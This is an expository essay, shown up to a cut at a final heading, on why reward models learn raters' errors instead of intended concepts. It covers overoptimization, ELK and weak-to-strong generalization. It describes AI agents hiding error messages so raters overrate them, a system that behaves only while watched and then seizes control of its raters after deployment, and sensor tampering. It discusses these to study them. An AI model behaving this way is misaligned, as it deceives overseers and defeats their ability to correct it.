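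Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold standard and trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score reached with each amount of data closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A curve proportional to √M fit much worse, with an R² of 0.803. The √(log M) curve still fit when a third of the labels were wrong, though slightly less closely.

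The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than that number suggests, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The theory also assumes that the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another, but a model that had learned the intended concept could judge answers unlike any in its data. All the test prompts were new, so any gains the proxies made on them came from generalization, which the theory represents only loosely through p. The experiment does show steeply diminishing returns. The formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues used human labels, so both studies measure how far a proxy departs from its labels but leave out any gap between the labels and what the overseer intended.

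### Labelling the policy's new outputs

Developers can respond to this problem by collecting labels on the policy's latest answers, retraining the reward model, and continuing to train the policy. The training data then includes cases where the proxy and the intended concept differ, and held-out accuracy on the new labels measures whether the reward model learned the concept.

The reply works for common and visible errors. Suppose a policy trained on the "confident" rule produces pairs of answers in which the confident answer is correct only half the time. On fresh labels with the same 20% error rate, the "confident" rule would match 50% of labels and the "correct" rule 80%. A hundred labels would usually expose the problem, and a few thousand might correct it.

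Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the developer divides a total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the rounds gives

d(α − β log d + β log k),

so relabelling increases the gold score by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, which means that 16 rounds bring four times the benefit of two. The α term doesn't change, so relabelling doesn't recover the effort that goes into selecting noise.

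This is a prediction, not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Each round also needs new human labels, which are expensive.

The argument from held-out accuracy applies again after every round of relabelling. The new labels are for outputs of the current policy, and a different proxy may fit both the old and the new labels. For example, a reward model that can no longer rely on confidence might use the number of citations instead, and the next policy would then produce more citations. If there were only a few possible rules, repeated relabelling would eventually rule out the wrong ones, but a large network can express far too many rules to eliminate this way. Relabelling works in practice to the extent that the proxies a network is likely to learn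 are few, or similar enough that correcting one corrects several.

A labelled sample can miss rare errors. If a policy gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 responses, a random sample of 5,000 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one. The developer can improve the odds by labelling the highest-scoring answers first, since an overrated answer is likely to be among them. But the policy must still produce the answer before anyone can label it, which is acceptable for a chatbot under test but much less so for an agent whose actions have immediate consequences. After release, users write new kinds of prompts, and a reward model that developers have stopped updating can't correct the policy's mistakes on them.

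Relabelling also requires raters who can recognize the error. If they believe confident wrong answers, they will approve those answers again, and the reward model will keep favoring confidence after each round of relabelling.

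## When the labels carry the raters' own errors

Raters make both random and systematic errors. Clicking the wrong button is a random error, unrelated to the content of the answer, and a developer can usually overcome such errors by collecting more labels. A rater who approves a false answer because it is well written makes a systematic error, and will probably repeat it on the next well-written false answer. Systematic errors are harder to deal with because a reward model that learns the rater's judgement, including these errors, predicts the labels better than one that has learned the intended concept.

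### What fifty wrong approvals cost

Suppose raters approve or reject 1,000 answers, and the overseer wants the labels to track correctness. The raters judge 950 answers correctly. The other 50 are false but polished, and the raters approve them all. The simple rule "approve correct answers" fails to predict the raters' labels on those 50. A longer rule, "approve correct answers, and also false ones if they are polished", predicts all 1,000 labels.

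Statisticians can weigh simplicity against fit by counting bits. They add the length of the rule to the length of the message that someone who already has the rule would need to reconstruct the labels. Under the rater rule this message is empty. Under the correctness rule, 5% of the labels are noise, and the most economical code spends log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.074 bits on each label that agrees with the rule and log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.32 bits on each label that doesn't:

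950 × 0.074 + 50 × 4.32 ≈ 286 bits.

The rater rule therefore fits better overall if the exception for polished answers takes fewer than 286 extra bits to describe, or about 36 characters of ordinary computer text. Whether the exception is that short depends on what the learner already represents. A learner that starts from nothing has to define polish, whereas a network trained on a large body of human writing may only need to adjust a few weights.

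If the same 50 errors had fallen at random, no description of the raters would have predicted which labels were wrong, so any extra bits used to encode the rater rule would have brought no benefit. Many real errors are partly predictable, because a polished false answer fools some raters and not others. The next table keeps the number of wrong labels at 50 and varies how predictable they are.

| Where the 50 errors occur | Bits for the labels, correctness rule | Bits for the labels, rater rule | Saving |
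|---|---|---|---|
| All of 50 polished false answers | 286 | 0 | 286 |
| Half of 100 polished false answers | 286 | 100 | 186 |
| A fifth of 250 polished false answers | 286 | 180 | 106 |
| At random among all 1,000 answers | 286 | 286 | 0 |

The saving grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the description of the exception stays the same length. Suppose polish is so hard to define that the exception takes 1,000 bits. The correctness rule alone then gives the shorter total description at first, but the exception saves 0.286 bits per label and makes up for its own length after about 3,500 labels. More data of the same kind therefore makes the intended concept a worse explanation of the labels.

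Asking several raters about each answer doesn't correct the errors they share, either. If each of five raters independently misjudges an answer 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if a polished false answer fools each rater 80% of the time, the majority approves it 94% of the time. The vote also hides most of the disagreement that might have alerted the overseer.

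### Image classifiers that tolerate mostly wrong labels

Experiments on image recognition seem to show that label errors hardly matter. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on standard image datasets after adding many randomly labeled examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network still classified 91% of test images correctly after training on 100 random labels for every reliable one.

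The network could learn because the random labels cancelled out. A hundred random labels spread evenly over ten digits give each digit ten, and the one reliable label brings the correct digit to eleven. That lead is small, but it always favors the correct digit. Learning from noisier labels takes a larger training set. With ten random labels for each reliable one, the network needed 2,000 reliable labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000.

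Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, including those that networks most often confuse with the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. If reward models behaved the same way, an overseer would only need raters who are right slightly more often than wrong.

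But the noise in these experiments could depend on the digit but not on the individual image. Suppose labellers read every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7. The most common label for those images is then wrong, and a network that has learned to predict labels will call them 7s. If those images make up 1% of the data, accuracy falls by about one percentage point, which few testers would notice. However, a policy trained on a reward model with a comparable fault can produce the misjudged cases often, however rare they are in the data.

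Wrong labels can also do more damage to a reward model than to a classifier. Rolnick and colleagues counted a prediction as right if the correct digit scored highest, so a minority of wrong labels could do little damage. A reward model's score reflects the whole approval rate. If raters approve 20% of polished false answers and 2% of plain false ones, the majority is right about both, but the scores that fit these rates are −1.4 and −3.9. A policy that can't find the correct answer can therefore still gain 2.5 points by polishing a false one.

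Noise that is independent of the true value slows optimization but doesn't necessarily reverse it. In the comments on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one reader reports having proved with Drake Thomas that the true value still rises without limit if extremes of both that value and the noise are rare enough. Another reader replies that the error isn't independent in many classic cases of Goodhart's law. For example, polish helps a false answer more than a correct one that raters would have approved anyway.

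### The dispute over learning the rating process

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of dangers from advanced AI on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict the errors too. He calls this a fact about the environment rather than the learner, since it holds for anything that predicts ratings well enough. He adds that an AI system that perfectly learned and maximized what raters reward would kill them.

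The claim about prediction follows from the arithmetic of the 286 bits, and it holds whenever the errors are regular and short to describe. The claim about killing requires much more, namely a very powerful optimizer and ratings that are badly wrong about something the optimizer can bring about. In the dialogue, Eli Tyre questions this second claim. He grants that a reward model with systematic errors would be wrong in places, but doesn't see why that would lose more than some value in those places.

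John Wentworth answers that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests data that are slightly off, whereas in many situations human ratings are nowhere near what people want. He recalls from memory that the length of a daily commute affects people's happiness far more than they expect, and that a crippling injury usually affects it less than they expect. A reader adds an example of people saying what sounds good. If asked how much to spend to save one child from leukaemia, most would say there is no limit, though no society could act on that answer. None of these errors is deadly by itself, and Wentworth uses his examples only to show how poor a guide ratings can be.

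Tyre also argues that if raters judge an AI system's own outputs, training selects outputs that look good but are bad, because raters punish the misrepresentations they catch and reward the rest. He suggests having people rate a fixed collection of outcomes from news reports or fiction, so that none of them has been selected to fool the raters. But he notes that instead of fooling the raters, the AI system would learn to exploit the reward model trained on their ratings.

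Wentworth argues that an AI system able to represent both human happiness and the process that produces the ratings would end up pursuing the ratings, because doing so earns more reward wherever ratings and happiness differ in training. The argument applies even more directly to a reward model, because developers train it to predict ratings.

"The process that produces the ratings" could mean several things. Wentworth imagines one deployed system that arranges whatever a hypothetical person would see in a few snapshots of the world and neglects everything else, another that locks the actual raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, and a third that fills the rating database with approvals. All three goals could fit the same training data.

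Tyre objects that raters would strongly penalize such behaviour if it came up in training. He also thinks the order of learning matters. Early in training, an AI system has no detailed model of how people produce ratings, and "don't hurt the humans" is a much easier idea to form. This simpler idea might persist after the system becomes able to model the raters. In the example of the polished answers, the simpler idea corresponds to the correctness rule, which is ahead for the first 3,500 labels. Tyre hopes that a learner that has settled on that rule will not switch when the rater rule overtakes it.

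He recognizes that this requires the system to generalize far enough but not too far. A system that learned only not to stab people with pine-handled knives might still use a birch-handled one, so it has to generalize to something like respect for people's bodies. But if it goes on to generalize all its training to "do what gets good ratings", the protection is lost.

Wentworth replies with the example of a system that understands how its developers train it. During training, it has the chance to put simulated people into the suits. It reasons that the real raters, who are watching, would rate this badly, so it refrains, and training rewards that reasoning. After deployment, it has the chance to put the real raters into the suits, reasons that the ratings would then be excellent, and does it. The system uses the same accurate model of the rating process in both situations. It has never planned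 to deceive anyone, and it may care only about the current episode.

Tyre still isn't convinced, but suspects he may be failing to picture the extreme case, where every reward favours the rating process at least slightly over the simple reading. Wentworth argues that an AI system is general only to the extent that it plans with a model of the world instead of relying on fixed urges. If so, an early habit would be less likely to survive in a more general system. He thinks humans are an unusual mixture of planning and urges. Tyre points out that GPT-4, then the leading language model, was already fairly general but looked to him more like a pile of overlapping heuristics than a planner. He is also somewhat encouraged that evolution gave people a desire for status that has carried over to careers and cultures unlike any in their past.

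The simulation story applies only to systems that plan, and a classic reward model doesn't plan. For a reward model, the narrower question is whether training stops at a simple rule that misses the raters' errors or continues to one that includes them. The bit count favours the rule that includes them in the long run, but developers usually make only one pass through the data, and training doesn't work by comparing the lengths of complete rules.

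### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful raters also make systematic errors if they can't see everything they are judging. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer while the rater reads a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about it, just as if the agent had never tried.

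Let s be what actually happened, o what the rater observed, and G(s) the true value of the whole run, known as its return. The rater holds a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges the run by its expected value under that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

The rater then compares two runs by the Bradley–Terry formula, with V, which measures how good a run looks, in place of the true return. If the developer assumes that the rater saw everything, the reward model learns V, and training on V produces the policy that looks best.

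Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed. When the log shows no message, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent didn't try, so the rater estimates the log's value at −1.

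| What the agent does | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −1 |

Training on these judgements favours hiding the errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to read an empty log as a hidden failure at least 80% of the time. Lang and colleagues found in a small simulation that the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

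They call this behaviour *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if raters overestimate its runs by more on average and it also looks better to them. In the table, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2. The definition does not depend on whether the agent intends to deceive.

Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the agent installs a package, and the default log prints nothing if the installation succeeds. The agent can instead produce a detailed log, which the rater finds tedious. Suppose the installation always succeeds and is worth 6 with the default log and 5 with the detailed one. A rater who believes an empty log means success only half the time values the default run at 3, so the agent learns to produce the detailed log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the policy reduces the rater's underestimates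 at the expense of true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

A more trusting rater would not necessarily fix this. If the rater is satisfied with seeing no output, the agent can earn the same approval by skipping the installation. When installations sometimes fail, skipping looks even better to the rater because it never produces an error message.

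Lang and colleagues prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows the formula exactly, which they consider optimistic about real people. If the rater also knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, the policy would look as good as it really was. For example, a rater who knew that this agent always hid its errors would read every empty log as a failure, and the hiding policy would appear to be worth 0.5, its true value.

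A developer who knows what the raters believe can correct for those beliefs, but the feedback may still leave the true return undetermined. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the rater considers both equally likely, the comparisons reveal only the average value of success with errors hidden and success with errors shown. The labels fit a value of 6 for each, but they also fit 106 for success with errors hidden and −94 for success with errors shown. A reward model that learned 106 and −94 would push the agent to hide errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater correctly.

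In general, two return functions produce identical feedback if the average of their difference, under the rater's belief, is the same for everything the rater might observe. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the *ambiguity*, counting only those that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the best policy, so it doesn't count. In the example with the silent log, the ambiguity is zero, so knowing the rater's beliefs accurately would be enough to recover the true return.

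### The vault and the diamond

An overseer could avoid much of this if the AI system reported what it knows. Tyre asks Wentworth whether ratings would become safe if raters could learn everything the AI knows. Wentworth says maybe, but with that much access he would rather work directly on the system's internals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about getting AI systems to report what they know.

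Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes current camera images and proposed actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted the misleading video.

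Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer and hope it will answer honestly in complicated ones. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If someone takes the diamond and tampers with the camera well enough to hide the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

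The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training questions, so the labels can't separate them. Likewise, a reward model for correctness could learn the intended concept, which corresponds to the direct translator, or the rater's judgement, which corresponds to the human simulator. Any mistake in the labels favours the simulator, which reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues largely set such mistakes aside, because the labels' failure to separate the two is worrying even when every label is correct.

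More cameras and more attentive raters might expose some tampering, but Christiano and colleagues warn that this approach may fail when a sufficiently sophisticated system carries out complex plans. They also consider richer training data, from raters who could answer more questions reliably because they had help from other AI systems or more time to think. But a reporter that simulates these better-informed raters would also fit the new labels, and would still give wrong answers where the predictor has information they lack.

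Another approach is to penalize the human simulator during training. A penalty on complexity might work if translation is simple. It could backfire if the predictor describes the world very differently from how people do, because the translation might then take longer to specify than a model of a person. A penalty on computation would count against a reporter that works through a person's whole train of thought, but a simulator might find shortcuts to the same answers. Christiano and colleagues conclude that none of the data strategies or penalties they examined is sufficient. According to *ARC's first technical report*, which announced their work, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

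Christiano and colleagues deliberately set a severe standard. One of them proposes a training method, another looks for any conceivable situation in which it would fail, and a single plausible counterexample is enough to reject it. A rejected method might still work on most real networks, and they say that generalizing honestly from easy questions seemed plausible to them at first sight.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

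They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress towards a solution or gained a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC's later approach, described in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. It aims to detect when an unusual process inside the model produces the usual prediction, which would remove the need to train an honest reporter. This programme has also met obstacles. In a May 2025 post listed in the collection *eliciting latent knowledge*, David Matolcsi discusses the part that requires estimating very low probabilities.

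*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turned the central difficulty into a theorem. The paper represents the developers, the AI agent and its surroundings as a network of causes and effects. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, so an honest agent can be mistaken. When an agent has enough ability and information, its honest answers are also true, which is why rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

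Their *evaluation simulator*, a broader version of the human simulator, gives whatever answer the evaluator considers most likely. The evaluator may be a person or another system. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator is perfect in training but errs elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or a simulator, because both can earn the highest reward on the training cases.

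In one of their examples, an agent judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training snippets and gets every one right. Later the agent sees code deliberately written with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. In training, saying whether the code was correct earned the same reward as saying what the engineer would say, but on this new code the two give different answers.

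The result about predictable mistakes is a limiting case of the 286 bits. An honest agent in that example would lose reward on the 50 polished false answers, so an agent that earns all the available reward can't be honest. Real networks rarely reach the maximum, and an overseer might accept or even want a model that fits the labels slightly less closely than it could. The theorem doesn't quantify how much reward a network must lose to stay honest.

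The result about perfect training labels applies only if the training method does not favour some agents over others that earn equal reward. It shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the problem of translating between different descriptions that ARC considers central. They offer no solution. Their second theorem does not apply if the training method favours honest agents over equally successful simulators, either because it examines the agent's internal workings or because the learner's inductive bias already favours honest agents.

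## Why a learner might favour the intended concept anyway

Labels alone rarely single out the intended concept, because other rules fit them as well or better. But a learner also has an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one fitting rule to another, and this bias might lead it to the intended concept. Networks learn to recognize trees and faces from a tiny fraction of the possible images, so some helpful bias must exist, but people disagree about how far it extends.

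### Counting the concepts

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the sceptical case by counting the possible concepts in a textbook example, where a program learns which days are good for tennis. The sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind each take one of two values, so there are 24 kinds of day. Any set of these kinds is a possible concept, which gives 2²⁴ concepts. The program considers only rules that specify values for some attributes and ignore the others, such as "warm and humid". There are 108 such rules, plus one that rejects every day.

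The next table extends the example. The label counts assume that each label rules out half of the remaining concepts.

| Attributes | Possible cases | All concepts | Labels needed | Concepts in the restricted format | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, as above | 24 | about 17 million | 24 | 109 | 7 |
| The same, plus water temperature | 48 | about 281 trillion | 48 | 325 | 9 |
| Forty yes-or-no attributes | about 1.1 trillion | 2^(2⁴⁰) | about 1.1 trillion | about 12 quintillion | 64 |

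The number 2^(2⁴⁰) has about 331 billion digits. A learner that considers every concept has to see every case, as with the 256 concepts built from three features. The restricted learner needs only 64 labels because its format excludes almost every concept in advance, including reasonable rules such as "sunny or warm". Yudkowsky concludes that learning is nearly all inductive bias, since the format rules out far more concepts than the labels do.

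In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky applies this to a proposal for safe AI. Bill Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that machines could learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that developers could then build the result into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky said such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine better than people at recognizing expressions would not be fooled by the smiley faces.

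Yudkowsky answers with a small dataset in which the positive examples are three smiles and the negative examples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later the machine encounters a new smile, a galaxy and a molecular smiley face. One rule accepts only the new smile, another also accepts the smiley face, and both fit the training data. The machine's choice between them depends on how it generalizes, but the correct choice depends on what people want, and the data do not contain that information.

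Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the problem because the right answer seems obvious to them. Hibbard can tell that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile, but only because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks has a different purpose and would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that nobody considered when labelling the old ones. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because life support did not exist then.

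### What the count leaves out

If training selected uniformly at random from all the concepts that fit the training labels, the network would be right on about half of new cases. Reward models do clearly better on held-out labels, so their training must favour a very unusual set of concepts. Nearly all of the 2^(2⁴⁰) concepts are patternless lists of cases, which developers don't worry about because networks are unlikely to learn them.

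The counting argument therefore predicts networks' behaviour poorly, though it correctly implies that their success depends on bias. To learn the intended concept, a network needs a bias that does more than exclude patternless lists, because length, a confident tone and the rater's judgement are regular properties too.

Readers of "Magical Categories" have argued about how well it has aged. Yudkowsky's example of naive optimism is someone who hopes to build a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Some readers point out that neural networks have since become very good at chess. Others reply that the famous systems also searched ahead and played against themselves, so they did not learn from labelled games alone.

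One reader asked a language model about the molecular smiley face and got the answer a person would want. Another replied that this is to be expected from a system trained to produce answers that people rate highly. A third countered that the model could not have given that answer without learning what people count as a smile.

The answer is good evidence that the language model represents the distinction, though a reward model built on it could still not use the distinction when scoring. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say he always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and worried only that it would not care about them. The 2008 post is less clear, because in it Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication" and says that no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good".

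### Does a learned face survive a search for the best face?

Yudkowsky also argues that human values are fragile. If someone left boredom out of a description of what people want, an AI following that description might repeat one excellent moment forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal, yet networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose when they generate faces. She shows eight generated faces that she did not select for quality, and all of them look ordinary.

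Grace thinks that leaving out a whole component is the kind of mistake people make when they draw something from memory or write down a list of values. She expects a network trained on many examples to make smaller errors, which more data would shrink further. She also notes that people differ in their values and may have learned them from examples themselves, so an AI could be slightly off and still fall within the human range. She makes one serious exception for an AI that pretends to share the intended values during training but has quite different ones.

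A critic answered that the image with the highest possible score for being a face would not look human. The discussion that followed centred on the difference between generating something and scoring it. Grace's pictures came from a generator, which produces images typical of its training data. One commenter set the generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face.

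Others objected that this was the wrong test. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one, which might be a single word repeated to the end of the page. They need a way to score essays that stays accurate when a system searches for the highest score. Similar searches against image classifiers have produced strange, distorted pictures that receive high scores.

A defender of Grace's analogy pointed out that image programs can combine a generator, which keeps the picture realistic, with a classifier, which steers it towards the requested subject. The critic replied that this trades quality for typicality, much as a KL penalty keeps a chatbot near its original behaviour. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce a good face, however hard the classifier steered it. If the best plans for the future are also unlike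 anything in the training data, staying close to the data would rule them out.

Another participant said that Grace had claimed only that a learned model of something complicated need not leave out anything important, not that classifiers could withstand such a search.

Both sides can be right about faces. But developers train policies to raise a reward model's score, so the critics' test is closer to how developers use the model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's scores for policies trained against proxy models first rose and then fell. Grace's analogy gives some reason to expect accurate scores on ordinary answers, but much less reason to trust the highest scores a policy can find.

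### Concepts that exist before the labels arrive

If a language model has already learned the intended concept from training on a large body of text, the labels only need to distinguish it from the other concepts the model has learned. Singling out one of 1,000 such concepts takes about ten well-chosen labels.

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) develops this idea for human values in general. Wentworth first explains that a model could predict people well without having a simple representation of their values. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would predict what that person does, and in that sense would contain their values, but nobody could find the values among the molecules. A molecular simulation of a forest would likewise contain trees but no simple representation of "tree".

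In many image networks, a single unit or a simple combination of units responds to trees, although nobody designed the network to have one. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about an object that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to a distant observer, but the fact that it is a tree does. A system with limited memory predicts better if it keeps the summary and discards the rest, so different systems should arrive at similar summaries.

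He estimates about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later stressed that he is more confident that such systems would represent the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, than the values themselves, which vary more between cultures.

The next step is to train on data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy, and a good enough learner would learn to model the process that produced them. Wentworth suggests that noisy data might help. With enough noise, human values and the collection process fit the data about equally well, and the learner may settle on human values because it already has that concept. The data must be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the details of how people produced them. He warns that there may be no level of data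 quality that meets both conditions.

In the example where polished answers fooled raters and polish was hard to describe, the learner favoured the intended concept until enough labels accumulated. A network that already represents polish would stop favouring the concept much sooner, or never favour it at all. Pretraining can therefore make the proxy easier to learn, as well as the concept.

Wentworth estimates a 10% to 20% chance that training would lead a system to use a simple representation of values, if one exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that one exists gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10% for the short term. He guesses half that for the long term. Part of his estimate relies on developers trying many training objectives and keeping those that seem to work. This selects systems that look right to the developers, which is a further proxy, and he expects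 that to be the main way the approach fails.

A reader of the post raised an objection that applies directly to reward models. The reader argued that a system that predicts people well will have a concept of what they value, but also concepts of what they say they value, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts will fit the labels better than the concept of what people value, and a close fit becomes more likely as the number of such concepts grows. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically the reason for his figure of 10% to 20%.

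Another commenter compared learning from labelled examples to watching a stranger, with whom you share no language, point to two power outlets. Anyone would guess that the stranger means power outlets rather than "places to avoid touching with a screwdriver". But he doubted that "human values" is as clear a target. In ordinary use, he argued, the phrase covers many contradictory ideas, and a machine that pursued it might produce a lot of public displays of virtue. The meaning an ideal philosopher would give it after long reflection is hardly a natural concept, since even the philosopher would not recognize ten examples of it. The commenter considered the 10% estimate much too high.

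Reward models often have an easier target than human values as a whole. Whether a proof is valid or a program runs does not depend on anyone's culture, and a language model's training text contains many examples of both. Helpfulness and good judgement are closer to human values in difficulty. For all of these targets, the rater's approval is also a familiar concept, because the training text contains many examples of people approving and disapproving of things.

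### Strong students and weak teachers

If labels mainly point to concepts that a network already has, a capable network should be able to learn from a teacher that makes mistakes and end up better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2023, in a study of what they called weak-to-strong generalization. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure, which later studies adopted:

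1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. The result is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* is then

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its teacher's errors would recover none of it.

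Burns and colleagues found that students usually outperformed their teachers, though they recovered much less of the gap on reward modelling than on many standard language tasks. They also tried a loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, so that it can disagree with a bad label. This helps if the student's initial predictions follow the intended concept, but if they favour long answers, the loss would strengthen that preference.

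A student can most easily surpass its teacher when the teacher's errors look random to it, as the wrong labels did to the digit classifiers. If the errors are systematic, a strong student may learn them very well. A small model's mistakes may also be a poor substitute for human ones, because language models are trained on a lot of text about what persuades people and so may imitate human errors more easily.

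*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reported less encouraging results when the weak model labelled data unlike its own training data. One experiment used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as blur. On 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the student did worse than its teacher, so the gap recovered was negative. With the figures above, a student that fell to 55% would have recovered −25%. The result matters for raters too, because a policy in training gives them answers unlike the ones they learned to judge.

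*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its framework, training on weak labels does not give a *consistent* estimate, one that approaches the right answer as the data grow. Mixing in data from another source generally does not help, because those data are biased too. The paper proposes a method with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical. This result is compatible with the gains Burns and colleagues measured, since a student can improve on its teacher and still converge on the wrong rule.

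### From easy cases to hard ones

Overseers might avoid rater errors by labelling only cases that people can judge reliably, and hope that the model extends the same concept to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Two studies from 2024 reported promising early results. Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems could judge solutions to harder ones.

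*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) disputes the optimistic reading. It measured difficulty by how models perform on each problem, and found that training on only easy or only hard data generalized to the other levels only to a limited extent. The disagreement may partly concern the meaning of "hard". A problem that people find hard may be easy for a language model, in which case a study that relied on human ratings would overstate how far the model had generalized.

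Transfer also depends on how new cases differ from the training data, not only on their distance from it. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen language models on 802 of the simpler instances of their tasks. Every training method except ordinary imitation of example answers improved results on more complex instances, and reinforcement learning did best. But training barely helped, and sometimes hurt, when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different representation. Presenting the training data in two stages restored much of the transfer.

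A model that had learned the procedure should have been able to use it in either format. The models had apparently learned something that worked on longer problems of the same kind but failed when the format changed. An overseer who had checked only longer problems would have missed this failure. Similarly, a reward model might learn a concept of correctness from short proofs that carries over to long proofs but not to legal arguments.

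*MetaLint* (2025) suggests that a written description of a rule may help a model more than the examples do. The task was to find where code breaks a stated style rule. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 examples of rules that a simple program can check, then tested it on harder rules collected by hand. Training with a description of each rule improved results on the hard rules. Another copy, trained on the same examples with a general request to find problems in the code, scored 0.00%.

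The zero result probably exaggerates the difference, because the scoring required the model to identify the particular kind of fault, which is hard for a model that has never learned to follow a rule's description. It is still a warning about binary labels, which record a verdict without the rule behind it. Most reward models are therefore closer to the second copy, although developers could also give them the written instructions that raters work from.

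### Could a careful learner extend a concept without limit?

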